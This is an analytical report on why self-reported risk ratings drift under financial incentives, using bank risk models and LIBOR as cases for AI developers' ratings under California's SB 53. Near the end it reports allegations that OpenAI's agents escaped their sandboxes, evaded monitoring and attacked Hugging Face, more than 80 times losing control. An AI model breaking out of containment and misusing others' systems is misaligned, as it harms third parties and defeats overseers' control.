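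Suppose a lower rating lets an AI developer release a model early and earn an extra $200 million (an invented figure), and the largest possible fine is $1 million, the ceiling for one violation of California's AI safety law. Even if the regulator were certain to catch the false report, the developer would come out $199 million ahead, so more inspection cannot fix this and the penalty has to rise. To cancel the gain, the penalty would have to be $400 million if the regulator had an even chance of proving the report false, and $4 billion if the chance were one in twenty. A real developer would also worry about lawsuits and its reputation, which could easily cost more than the fine. Bonds and insurance can further raise what the developer stands to lose.

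### Reports that nobody can prove false

So far p has been a fixed number, but it depends on what the company reports. Suppose the defensible ratings for a model run from 4 to 8 on a ten-point danger scale. Its developer privately thinks 6 is right, and safeguards costing $200 million apply at ratings of 5 or above.

If the developer reports 2, a competent examiner can probably show that the figure is wrong. But if it reports 4.5, an examiner who would have said 7 can only disagree, because 4.5 lies inside the range. The chance of proving a violation, p, then falls towards zero, and the expected fine, p × F, falls with it. Even a $10 billion fine has almost no effect in that case, so a developer that cares only about money will pick a figure between 4 and 5.

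An examiner might still prove that the developer did not believe its own figure. Lehman's internal emails hurt its case against Assured in this way. But staff who know this can be careful about what they write, and a committee may never record a private view that differs from its published one. People who would benefit from a low answer may also come to believe it, and then there is no lie to find. A higher fine does little about these problems. Narrowing the range, for example by agreeing on test methods beforehand, would help more, as would reducing what the developer gains by reporting a figure just under the threshold.

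### Why silence does not give a company away

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed why a seller might reveal everything voluntarily. This well-known result in economics suggests that outsiders need not worry much about what companies hide.

In a simple model, ten sellers have goods of different quality, ranked from 1 to 10. Each can prove its quality at no cost or stay silent, but none can lie. If all ten stay silent, buyers pay for the average quality, 5.5, so the seller with quality 10 does better by proving it. The average of the remaining nine is then 5, so the seller with quality 9 proves it too. This continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from proof, and buyers treat anyone who stays silent as the worst. By the same reasoning, customers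 would assume the worst about a developer that published no results on biological weapons.

The result depends on buyers knowing that the seller knows its own quality. Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), dropped that assumption. Suppose qualities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and only half the sellers have tested their goods. A silent seller may be hiding a bad result or may simply have no result, and buyers cannot tell which. They pay a silent seller the average quality of everyone who stays silent. A seller that has tested its goods therefore stays silent if its result is below that average, t. The silent group consists of the untested half, whose average is 50, and the tested sellers with results below t, whose average is t/2. So t must satisfy

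t = (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × t/100 × t/2) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × t/100),

which gives a t of about 41. Tested sellers with results below 41 hide among the untested and get paid as if their quality were 41. If 90% of sellers have tested their goods, t drops to about 24, so less bad news stays hidden, but some still does. When a developer's system card leaves out a test, readers face the same problem, since the developer may never have run it. A rule that forces every developer to run the test would take away that excuse.

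The result also fails if buyers cannot check what sellers tell them. A seller with quality 20 can then claim 90, so buyers discount every claim, including the true ones. Outsiders often cannot check a developer's statement that its safeguards held up in internal testing. Plosser and Santos point out that banks also have a reason not to disclose risk, because a bank that admits to more risk has to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs its losses.

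### Checking forecasts against trading losses

The best evidence on how self-reporting works comes from banks. Regulators have let large banks measure their own risk since the 1990s, and researchers can compare many of the banks' reports with what happened next.

Banks report a figure for their trading called value-at-risk. At the usual 99% level, it is the loss that the bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. The bank chooses the model, including how much past data to use and how volatile it assumes markets to be. The Basel rules, the international standards for bank supervision, then required the bank to hold capital of at least three times its value-at-risk over a ten-day period, so a lower figure meant it could hold less capital.

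Regulators check these figures by back-testing, or comparing forecast losses with actual ones. Each day on which a bank loses more than its value-at-risk counts as an exception, and a bank with an accurate model should have about two and a half a year. A bank stays in the green zone with up to four exceptions and enters the yellow zone with five to nine. In the yellow zone it must show that its model is sound, and its multiplier begins to rise from three. At ten exceptions the multiplier reaches its maximum of four, and regulators may make the bank use a harsher standard model.

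Chance makes this check less reliable. If daily results follow a bell curve, a bank that understates its value-at-risk by 12% will average about five exceptions a year, twice as many as it should, but still has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. An honest bank has an 11% chance of landing outside it. The extra capital charge is also mild. A bank that understates its risk by a quarter and gets the top multiplier of four holds three times its true value-at-risk, the same as an honest bank in the green zone. Its only real penalties are added scrutiny and the risk of losing permission to use its model.

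Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, tested whether banks took advantage of this. They collected 497 quarterly observations from the financial filings of 16 large commercial banks in the US, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013, and checked whether a bank had more exceptions in the quarter after its capital had fallen. Exceptions are useful to count because bigger gambles alone should not produce more of them. A bank that takes bigger gambles should report a bigger value-at-risk, and its losses should still exceed that figure only one day in a hundred.

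Banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to the 0.63 expected from an accurate model. After a typical-sized fall in capital (one standard deviation), a bank had 1.17 more, controlling for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them in the same quarter. In the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman failed, the same fall was associated with 4.35 more exceptions. Under some simplifying assumptions, Begley and colleagues estimate that a bank with capital one standard deviation lower understated its risk by about 20%. Sizova, who hand-collected a larger data set, also found evidence of under-reporting.

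Timing explains much of this. By reporting low, a bank short of capital saves money when new capital is hardest to raise. Any penalty arrives several quarters later, when capital may be cheaper. In the honesty condition, G is highest in a crisis, while F shrinks because the bank pays it later. The reports were therefore least reliable during crises, when regulators most needed them.

Another possible explanation is that weak banks simply had bad models and the crisis exposed them. To address this, Begley and colleagues looked at the border between the green and yellow zones. A bank already heading for the yellow zone will face extra scrutiny anyway, so it has less to lose from understating its risk, but its model is probably about as good as that of a bank just below the border. Banks with four to eight exceptions in the previous three quarters averaged 2.38 in the next one, against 0.28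 for banks with three or fewer. The gap hardly shrank when the researchers compared only banks close to the border. This is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than the link with capital, because only 24 observations were on the yellow side and a bank with a bad model would also tend to have many exceptions quarter after quarter.

Some banks have instead overstated their risks. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, used daily data from the six largest Canadian banks. They found two exceptions in 7,354 trading days, when accurate reports would have produced 74. They attribute this partly to extreme caution and partly to banks adding up the risks of separate businesses without allowing enough for losses in one to offset gains in another. The 16 banks in the other study were also cautious before the crisis, with only 0.09 exceptions a quarter from 2002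 to 2006.

Both findings are consistent with the honesty condition. A bank with plenty of capital gains little by understating its value-at-risk and would rather avoid questions from its regulator, so it reports high. The same bank may report low when it is short of capital. An assessor's record in easy years is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave under pressure. A developer that rated its models cautiously when it had no urgent need to release them might rate them less cautiously when it does.

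Back-testing also depends on who supplies the results. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010) found that many banks tested their models against profit figures that included fees, commissions and gains from trading within the day, which value-at-risk is not meant to cover. Suppose a bank with a value-at-risk of $10 million loses $11 million on its positions and earns $2 million in fees. It records a loss of only $9 million, so it reports no exception. Flawed models could pass this way, and the bank could hold less capital.

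Back-testing needs losses that happen often. A trading desk gets about 250 results a year. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand when it is really one in a hundred. Ten years without a catastrophe would be 99% likely at the developer's rate and about 90% likely at the true rate, so an outsider would learn almost nothing from them. Even at the true rate, it would take around 300 years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one catastrophe. Developers could back-test forecasts of more frequent events, such as how often users get past a filter, but a good record on those would not establish that the catastrophe estimate was right.

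### Loans that set their own capital requirement

Loan defaults are rarer than bad trading days, but a large bank has thousands of borrowers, so researchers can compare its forecasts with actual defaults after a year or two.

Under the second version of the Basel rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could use its own estimate of each borrower's probability of default to calculate how much capital to hold against the loan. Supervisors first had to approve the model for each group of loans, and they worked through the groups over several years. In the meantime, a bank's estimates determined how much capital it held against some loans, while the same kind of estimate had no effect on capital for others.

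Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used this delay in *The limits of model-based regulation*. They studied loans from the 45 banks that had adopted the new approach, as recorded in the German central bank's register of large loans for 2008 to 2012. Many firms borrowed from two of these banks at once, and both banks estimated the chance that the firm would default within a year. Sometimes the estimate determined the capital requirement at one bank but not at the other. In those cases, the estimate was 22% to 29% lower at the bank where it determined the requirement.

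Actual defaults did not justify the lower figures. In every year, loans under the new approach defaulted more often than the banks' models had predicted, and on average they defaulted more often than loans still awaiting approval for it. Behn and colleagues calculate that if the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more for the unsecured part of these loans. The study period began with a recession, so default rates from a longer period might give a smaller shortfall. But bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap, because it persisted through the recovery.

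The understatement was worst where it saved the most capital. Under the formula, required capital rises fastest with estimated risk for the safest borrowers, so a small cut in an already low estimate reduces capital sharply. For the quarter of loans they rated safest, banks estimated an average default rate of 0.06%, but the actual rate was 0.53%. For the quarter they rated riskiest, the actual rate was only 1.2 times the estimate. Banks with less capital also gave lower estimates for the same firm in the same year. Bank size fits the pattern less well, since larger banks understated less.

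The banks seem to have known more than they reported. They charged higher interest on the loans they rated less likely to default, an average of 8.8% against 7.9%, and it is hard to see why a bank would charge more for a loan it believed was safer. This evidence is less solid than the default figures, because Behn and colleagues had to infer the interest rates by matching loan records with company accounts, which they could do for only a small part of the sample.

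Banks could understate risk without falsifying any numbers. When an existing loan moved to the new approach, the bank's estimate for it did not change significantly. The understatement was larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before. Behn and colleagues suggest that once a model determined capital, banks had less reason to enter unfavorable information that is hard to verify, such as a loan officer's doubts about a firm's managers. They compare this with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people have a stake in it. The approved models were slightly better than the others at ranking borrowers from safe to risky, but their risk estimates were too low. A supervisor who checked only the ranking would have been reassured. An AI developer could likewise design good tests and still, without lying, leave out its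 engineers' misgivings when it turned the results into a rating.

### Several banks, one loan

An outsider who cannot wait for defaults can compare different assessors' estimates of the same risk. Banks often share a large loan to one company, and in the US each of the biggest banks gives regulators its own estimate of that company's risk. Plosser and Santos used these reports for 15 banks and nearly 15,000 loans between 2010 and 2013. For each loan, they measured how far each bank's estimate was from the group's middle estimate.

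Some banks' estimates were consistently low and others' consistently high. On average, one bank's were 25% below the middle and another's 69% above. Banks with less capital tended to report less risk. A main capital ratio one percentage point lower went with default-risk estimates 0.07 percentage points lower on average, about a tenth of the typical estimate. The pattern also appeared when Plosser and Santos followed individual banks over time, so a permanent taste for risk at some banks does not explain it. It was stronger for privately held borrowers, where outsiders know less and banks have more discretion. Low-capital banks' estimates were also less closely related to the interest rates on their loans, which suggests that these banks left things they knew out of their estimates.

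US regulators had set no specific penalty for a model that performed poorly, so F was small and uncertain. Many of the banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital, though they could expect that to change. The study's main limit is that it measures banks against each other, so if all 15 were too optimistic, the middle estimate would be too low as well. Plosser and Santos also warn that banks which expect regulators to compare them may start reporting what they think the others will report. The same could happen if several outside assessors rated an AI model and each wanted to avoid standing out.

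Other researchers have found much less bias. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, looked at 659 shared loans held by nine large US banks in 2011. When two banks estimated the same borrower's chance of default, their estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of each other half the time, compared with a typical estimate of 0.36%. Most banks' estimates were not consistently higher or lower than the rest.

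The banks disagreed more, and more consistently, about how much they would lose if a borrower defaulted. The typical estimate was about 41% of the loan. One bank was on average 13 percentage points below the middle bank, and another was 17 points above it. For an identical set of loans, the bank with the highest estimates would have had to hold twice as much capital as the bank with the lowest. Firestone and Rezende do not conclude that the lowest bank was cheating. The rules allow banks to differ in how they manage and measure losses, and banks that expected smaller losses also took larger shares of the loans, as they would if they believed their own estimates. Even for ordinary corporate loans with decades of data, the range of defensible estimates was wide enough to double a capital requirement, so no supervisor could have designed a fine that would penalize a bank for choosing the low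 end.

*An analysis of the consistency of banks' internal ratings* (Berg and Koziol, 2017) found a similar result for 40 German banks and 17,000 borrowers. Estimates for the same borrower varied widely, but which bank had made the estimate explained only 5% of the variation, so most of the disagreement did not come from some banks always estimating low. A bank can still save a lot of capital through a consistent bias that is barely visible in any single estimate, because the bias adds up across thousands of loans while random errors largely cancel out. A developer that releases a few major models a year produces far too few ratings for outsiders to average out the noise, so a bias of the same size would be much harder to detect.

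### LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, often could not be checked against losses or actual trades. Each working day, each bank on a panel of large banks estimated the interest rate at which it could borrow from other banks. For dollar loans, the administrator dropped the highest and lowest quarters of the answers and averaged the rest. Lenders and traders around the world used the average to calculate payments on mortgages, company loans and swaps with a face value of hundreds of trillions of dollars.

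The banks that answered had a stake in the result. Traders at Barclays and elsewhere asked the colleagues who sent in the rates to move them up or down, usually by a few hundredths of a percentage point, to suit the bank's swaps. From 2007, Barclays managers also had their staff submit lower rates, because each bank's answer appeared under its name and the press took a high one as a sign that other banks did not trust that bank. Dropping the extreme answers only partly protected the average, because a bank that moved its answer from the middle to the bottom pushed another low answer into the average.

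In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay US and British authorities about $450 million, and other banks later paid more. Regulators could prove misconduct largely because traders had put their requests in writing, but proving that a particular rate was false was much harder. In *United States v. Connolly* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York overturned the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders who had sought favorable submissions. The banks were answering a hypothetical question with a range of defensible answers, and prosecutors had not shown that Deutsche Bank would have been unable to borrow at the rates it stated.

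British courts were stricter at first. The judge at the 2015 trial of Tom Hayes, a former UBS and Citigroup trader, told the jury in effect that a rate could not be honest if trading interests had influenced it. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed his conviction because the jury should have decided for itself whether the submissions were genuine opinions. The court added that a properly instructed jury would have had ample evidence to convict him. Under this ruling, a motive to skew a judgment is evidence of dishonesty but does not prove it.

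Regulators eventually gave up on repairing LIBOR. Andrew Bailey, then head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, said in 2017 that the panel banks for one combination of currency and loan period had made only fifteen qualifying loans in all of 2016, yet they had to state a rate every working day. Most dollar contracts now use the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates from more than a trillion dollars a day of actual overnight loans backed by US government debt. Sterling contracts use SONIA, which the Bank of England calculates from actual overnight borrowing. The last panel for dollar LIBOR closed in June 2023.

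The dollar rate that replaced LIBOR is much harder to distort because a bank would have to make real loans at a bad price to move it. LIBOR was supposed to rise when banks became riskier borrowers, but the new rate mostly does not, because it is based on loans backed by government debt. Regulators accepted this narrower measure because they could observe it every day.

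## Where AI laws and contracts rely on the developer's own judgment

California's main AI safety law, SB 53, contains a test much like the ones courts apply to a determining party. The law, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and forbids them to mislead anyone about it. But it excuses false or misleading statements that were made honestly and reasonably.

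### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight.

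Under California's SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of third-party assessors, and the risks of using its own models internally. The law sets no thresholds itself. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for lawmakers shortly before they passed the bill, explains that developers only have to disclose whether and how they assess and manage these risks. On that reading, a developer could set a very high threshold, or use no outside assessors, as long as it disclosed this.

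The developer must then keep its published promises, and it faces a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking one. This turns voluntary commitments into legal duties, but it also gives developers a reason to make fewer or vaguer promises. A developer may rewrite its framework at any time. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve either. So the law would not have stopped Anthropic from rewording its novel-weapons threshold two weeks before it released Mythos 5.

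When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. It does not have to publish the underlying test records, and it may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it keeps the full text for five years. The developer sends summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, and the public has no right to see them.

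### When a false statement is excused

SB 53 bans covered developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their own frameworks. Neither ban mentions any particular kind of document, so a blog post or a comment to a reporter could break the law as easily as a system card. Both bans exempt a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

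A developer needs both halves of the exception, so sincerity does not excuse a careless claim and plausibility does not excuse a dishonest one.

It is less clear how closely a judge would examine reasonableness. New York courts have examined it more closely than English courts in cases about similar wording in swap contracts, and a California judge could follow either approach. The legislature listed reasonableness separately from good faith, so reasonableness must require more than honesty, which favors the stricter approach. But the words "under the circumstances" point to what the developer could have known at the time, so a later discovery that the model was dangerous would not defeat the excuse.

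The law also doesn't specify who has to prove that the exception for statements applies. Its whistleblower provisions do assign the burden of proof. Once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Courts usually expect the party that relies on an exception to prove it, and the developer has the records, but a defendant would probably dispute that it has the burden.

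### How the exception entered the bill

Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Newsom had asked a group of experts to propose an alternative, and SB 53 was meant to carry out their report. The Assembly committee first approved it by ten votes to none. By September 5, 2025, the bill had become much narrower, and the committee's analysis attributes the changes to opponents' concerns. Newsom signed it on September 29.

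Two of those changes directly affect self-assessment. Lawmakers added the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, which the earlier ban lacked, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection does not attribute either change to a particular company or lobby. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, three other business groups opposed it unless amended, and Anthropic supported it.

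There is a good argument for the exception. SB 53 requires developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk, which nobody can measure precisely. If the state could punish every assessment that turned out to be wrong, developers would protect themselves with caveats and publish as little as the law allowed. Customers and regulators would then learn less from honest developers, whose statements are the most useful.

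Other amendments made the exception harder to police. Lawmakers removed the earlier bill's requirement for independent audits from 2030, in which an auditor could have checked whether a developer's tests supported its public claims. They also took risk assessments of internally used models out of public view and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections. The remaining protections cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, who may report a substantial danger or a violation to the Attorney General. Those employees are the most likely to know that a developer privately disbelieves its own rating. A contractor who tested the same model might also know, but would take a greater risk by reporting it.

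Cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million makes little difference to a developer like the one in the earlier example, which gained $200 million from a low rating. Neither fine would have changed its decision. The cut matters more for companies near the bottom of the covered range. The bill originally defined large developers as those with revenue over $100 million, so the maximum fine could reach about 10% of the smallest one's revenue. Under the final law, it is at most 0.2%. The limit applies to each violation, though, so a developer that repeated a false claim in several places might pay the maximum several times.

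### A duty about statements and a duty about results

The duty in the 2002 ISDA agreement covers both the procedure behind a valuation and its result. SB 53 regulates what a developer says about its assessment, so a poor assessment does not by itself violate the law unless the developer's own framework promised a better one. Suppose four developers each have a model that would significantly help someone make a biological weapon.

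| Developer | What it did | Under SB 53's ban on misleading statements | Under a duty like ISDA's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ran no tests, but claimed that testing had found no significant help | Violation | Breach |
| B | Asked the model a few textbook questions and sincerely reported no significant help | Violation, unless a court finds the report reasonable | Breach |
| C | Ran the best tests then available and reported no significant help | Excused | Probably no breach |
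| D | Asked the same textbook questions, said openly that they proved little, and released the model | Probably no violation | Breach |

The difference is clearest with Developer D, whose testing was as poor as B's but who described it truthfully. The state therefore has little basis for a claim under the ban on misleading statements. Under the ISDA duty, a judge could find the procedure unreasonable and then work out a better figure. Under SB 53, a judge can only impose a penalty, and cannot replace a developer's rating or order it to add safeguards.

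The two systems also differ in who can bring a challenge. Under ISDA, the other party to the swap can sue, but only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. A hospital that bought the model, an insurer that covered it or a person whom it harmed would have to rely on other laws, whose remedies SB 53 preserves. The Attorney General has less personal reason to challenge a doubtful rating than Lehman's administrators had to pursue $485 million. But he can issue subpoenas without first suing, and he can act for people who have no contract with the developer.

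When New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act, a similar bill, in June 2025, the bill forbade large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements in or about their safety documents. The state would have had to prove that B knew its report was wrong, so B would have had a complete defense if it sincerely believed the report, however careless its testing. California's wording exposes B to a penalty because it requires the report to be reasonable as well as sincere. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York bill in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would rewrite it to follow California's law more closely.

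### GPT-5.3-Codex and the ambiguous rule

An early public dispute over SB 53 concerned the meaning of a developer's own rule. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman said the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. This safety framework requires special safeguards for such models, intended to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards, breaking a promise that SB 53 had just made binding.

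OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, it had written that the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, to conclude that the model lacked this ability. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

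OpenAI had therefore decided what the rule meant and whether the model met the condition, both in its own favor. Critics disputed both decisions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It argued that OpenAI could not show that the new model lacked autonomy, and should at least have clarified the rule before the release. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

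The exception would protect a sincere and reasonable reading by OpenAI of its own framework only if the state alleged that OpenAI had misled the public about following it. The California Legislature attached the exception only to the ban on misleading statements, so it would not apply to a claim that OpenAI had failed to follow the framework. For that claim, a judge would have to decide what the framework required. OpenAI's sincerity might lower the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation was, but it would not make the reading correct.

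In other areas of law, courts are wary of people who interpret their own unclear rules. If the usual methods of interpretation leave a contract unclear, California courts read it against the party that caused the uncertainty. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that judges should accept a federal agency's reading of its own regulation only if the regulation is truly ambiguous and the reading is reasonable and reflects the agency's considered judgment, not a convenient position taken for a lawsuit.

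Neither rule applies directly, because a safety framework is not a contract with the public and a developer is not an agency. OpenAI could also argue that it is unfair to fine a company under a rule that gave no clear warning, but that argument is weak when the company wrote the rule and could have clarified it at any time. SB 53 also requires courts to interpret it liberally to serve its purposes, one of which is to let outsiders know what developers have promised. Resolving every ambiguity in the developer's favor would give developers a reason to keep their promises vague.

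A sensible compromise would let a developer rely on any reasonable reading it had published before it had a model that the reading affected. OpenAI published its reading in the same document as the model's rating, so outsiders could not tell whether it chose that reading before or after seeing the results. Knowles applied similar logic when he ruled against National Power and did not let the company replace its figure once the dispute was under way. To its credit, OpenAI stated its reading openly, which allowed critics to object to it.

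Even a clear defeat for OpenAI might have changed little about the model's safety. The company could have amended the framework before the release, published a justification within 30 days, and launched GPT-5.3-Codex with the same safeguards. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called this a low floor because a developer may adopt almost any plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it.

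### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over its agents' July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face and related incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 parties he has yet to identify. The caption cites two statutes: the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a law that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers a whole community. The caption does not cite SB 53.

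Bonta alleges that OpenAI gave the public several misleading assurances about how it tested its models. It said that experimental sessions were strictly controlled and constantly overseen, that it monitored its models robustly, and that its sandboxes (isolated computer environments) were strong enough to prevent the models from breaking out and doing damage. According to Bonta, in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. He adds that, by its own account, OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. He also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient.

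Some of these assurances are easier to disprove than others. A court can check a claim of constant oversight against monitoring records. Whether a sandbox was strong enough is a matter of judgment, and a model's escape shows only that the judgment was wrong, not that it was unreasonable. Outsiders can therefore check more when a developer describes what it does than when it describes how safe it is.

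California can avoid SB 53's exception by using the older Unfair Competition Law. Under that law, courts treat a statement as fraudulent if it was likely to deceive the public, even if the business did not know it was false. A developer can therefore violate the law through an honest mistake that SB 53 would excuse. Bonta also does not have to show that the statements concerned a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, as SB 53 would require. OpenAI can still argue that phrases such as "appropriate safeguards" are too vague to mislead anyone.

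The remedies are also broader. Bonta is asking for court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the return of money, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, 400 times as much, but violations can add up quickly if a court counts every misleading communication. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

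The state could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, because violating another law can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The amendments to SB 53 would limit how much this helps, because they restricted some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. A developer therefore does not have to report a loss of control as such unless it causes death or bodily injury.

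Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI. Bonta writes that the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A developer that looks for such cases and counts them honestly gives a prosecutor more evidence than one that never looks. If courts treat a high count as proof of bad conduct, other developers will have a reason to count less carefully.

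Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding details about the full set of incidents. He says it answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, his subpoenas had produced less supporting detail after months of incidents than a bankrupt bank receives automatically under Section 6(d) of the ISDA agreement.

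OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told reporters that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had worked constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so. He adds in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that since the attack OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals.

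Bonta makes his allegations on "information and belief", and no court has ruled on them. A public interest law nonprofit also sued over the attack in a California court on September 29, according to *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026). Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, but private parties can still sue under other laws.

### The AGI clause

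Under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest early investor, OpenAI's judgment about its own technology once had a direct financial effect. Microsoft had rights to use OpenAI's models, except for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had built AGI, and that decision could have cut Microsoft off from the most valuable models.

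OpenAI stood to gain here by finding that its model was more capable, the opposite of its incentive in a safety assessment. It could in principle have told Microsoft that a model was transformative and told regulators that the same model was below a danger threshold. The claims would not strictly have contradicted each other, because the definitions differed, but each would have been evidence about whether the other was true. Assured was in a similar position when it used one set of values in its accounts and another against Lehman.

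The definition left a lot of room for judgment about which work counted as economically valuable, how to compare a model with human workers, and how much supervision an autonomous system could have. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial standard: OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. That was easier to measure than superiority to humans, but it still required a forecast if the profits had not yet arrived.

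In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also made less depend on that declaration. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, so it could no longer end those payments by its own declaration.

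The panel would have given the judgment to people without the same stake in the answer, but AGI would have been just as hard to define. The panel members' independence would also have depended on who chose and paid them. In April 2026 the companies largely removed the issue by agreeing that OpenAI's revenue payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of its technological progress. Microsoft kept its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. Regulators made a similar change when they replaced LIBOR, which relied on banks' own estimates, with a rate based on actual loans.

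Lawmakers cannot replace every risk rating with a date, because the right safeguards depend on what a model can do. But SB 53 already uses two observable facts, computing power and revenue, to define which companies it covers. California's Department of Technology recommends updates to those definitions each year, and the law directs it to aim for ones that people other than the developer can verify. The law has no such requirement for the thresholds in a safety framework, which determine how much protection a dangerous model gets.

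## How a developer reaches a risk rating, and how far it depends on the developer's choices

A developer makes about eight decisions in getting from a threat to a published rating. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the model on September 1, 2026, is detailed enough to trace all of them. Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of CB-2, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

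### From the threat to the score

A developer first decides which kinds of harm count. In chemistry and biology, Anthropic looks mainly at catastrophes, and at whether a model can help an attacker through the long series of tasks needed to cause one. An assessor who gave equal weight to smaller attacks would probably reach a higher rating, because smaller attacks take less skill. Anthropic's choice suits a policy about catastrophic risk, but someone who reads only the word "low" may not realise that the risk of a poisoning with twenty victims hardly affects the rating.

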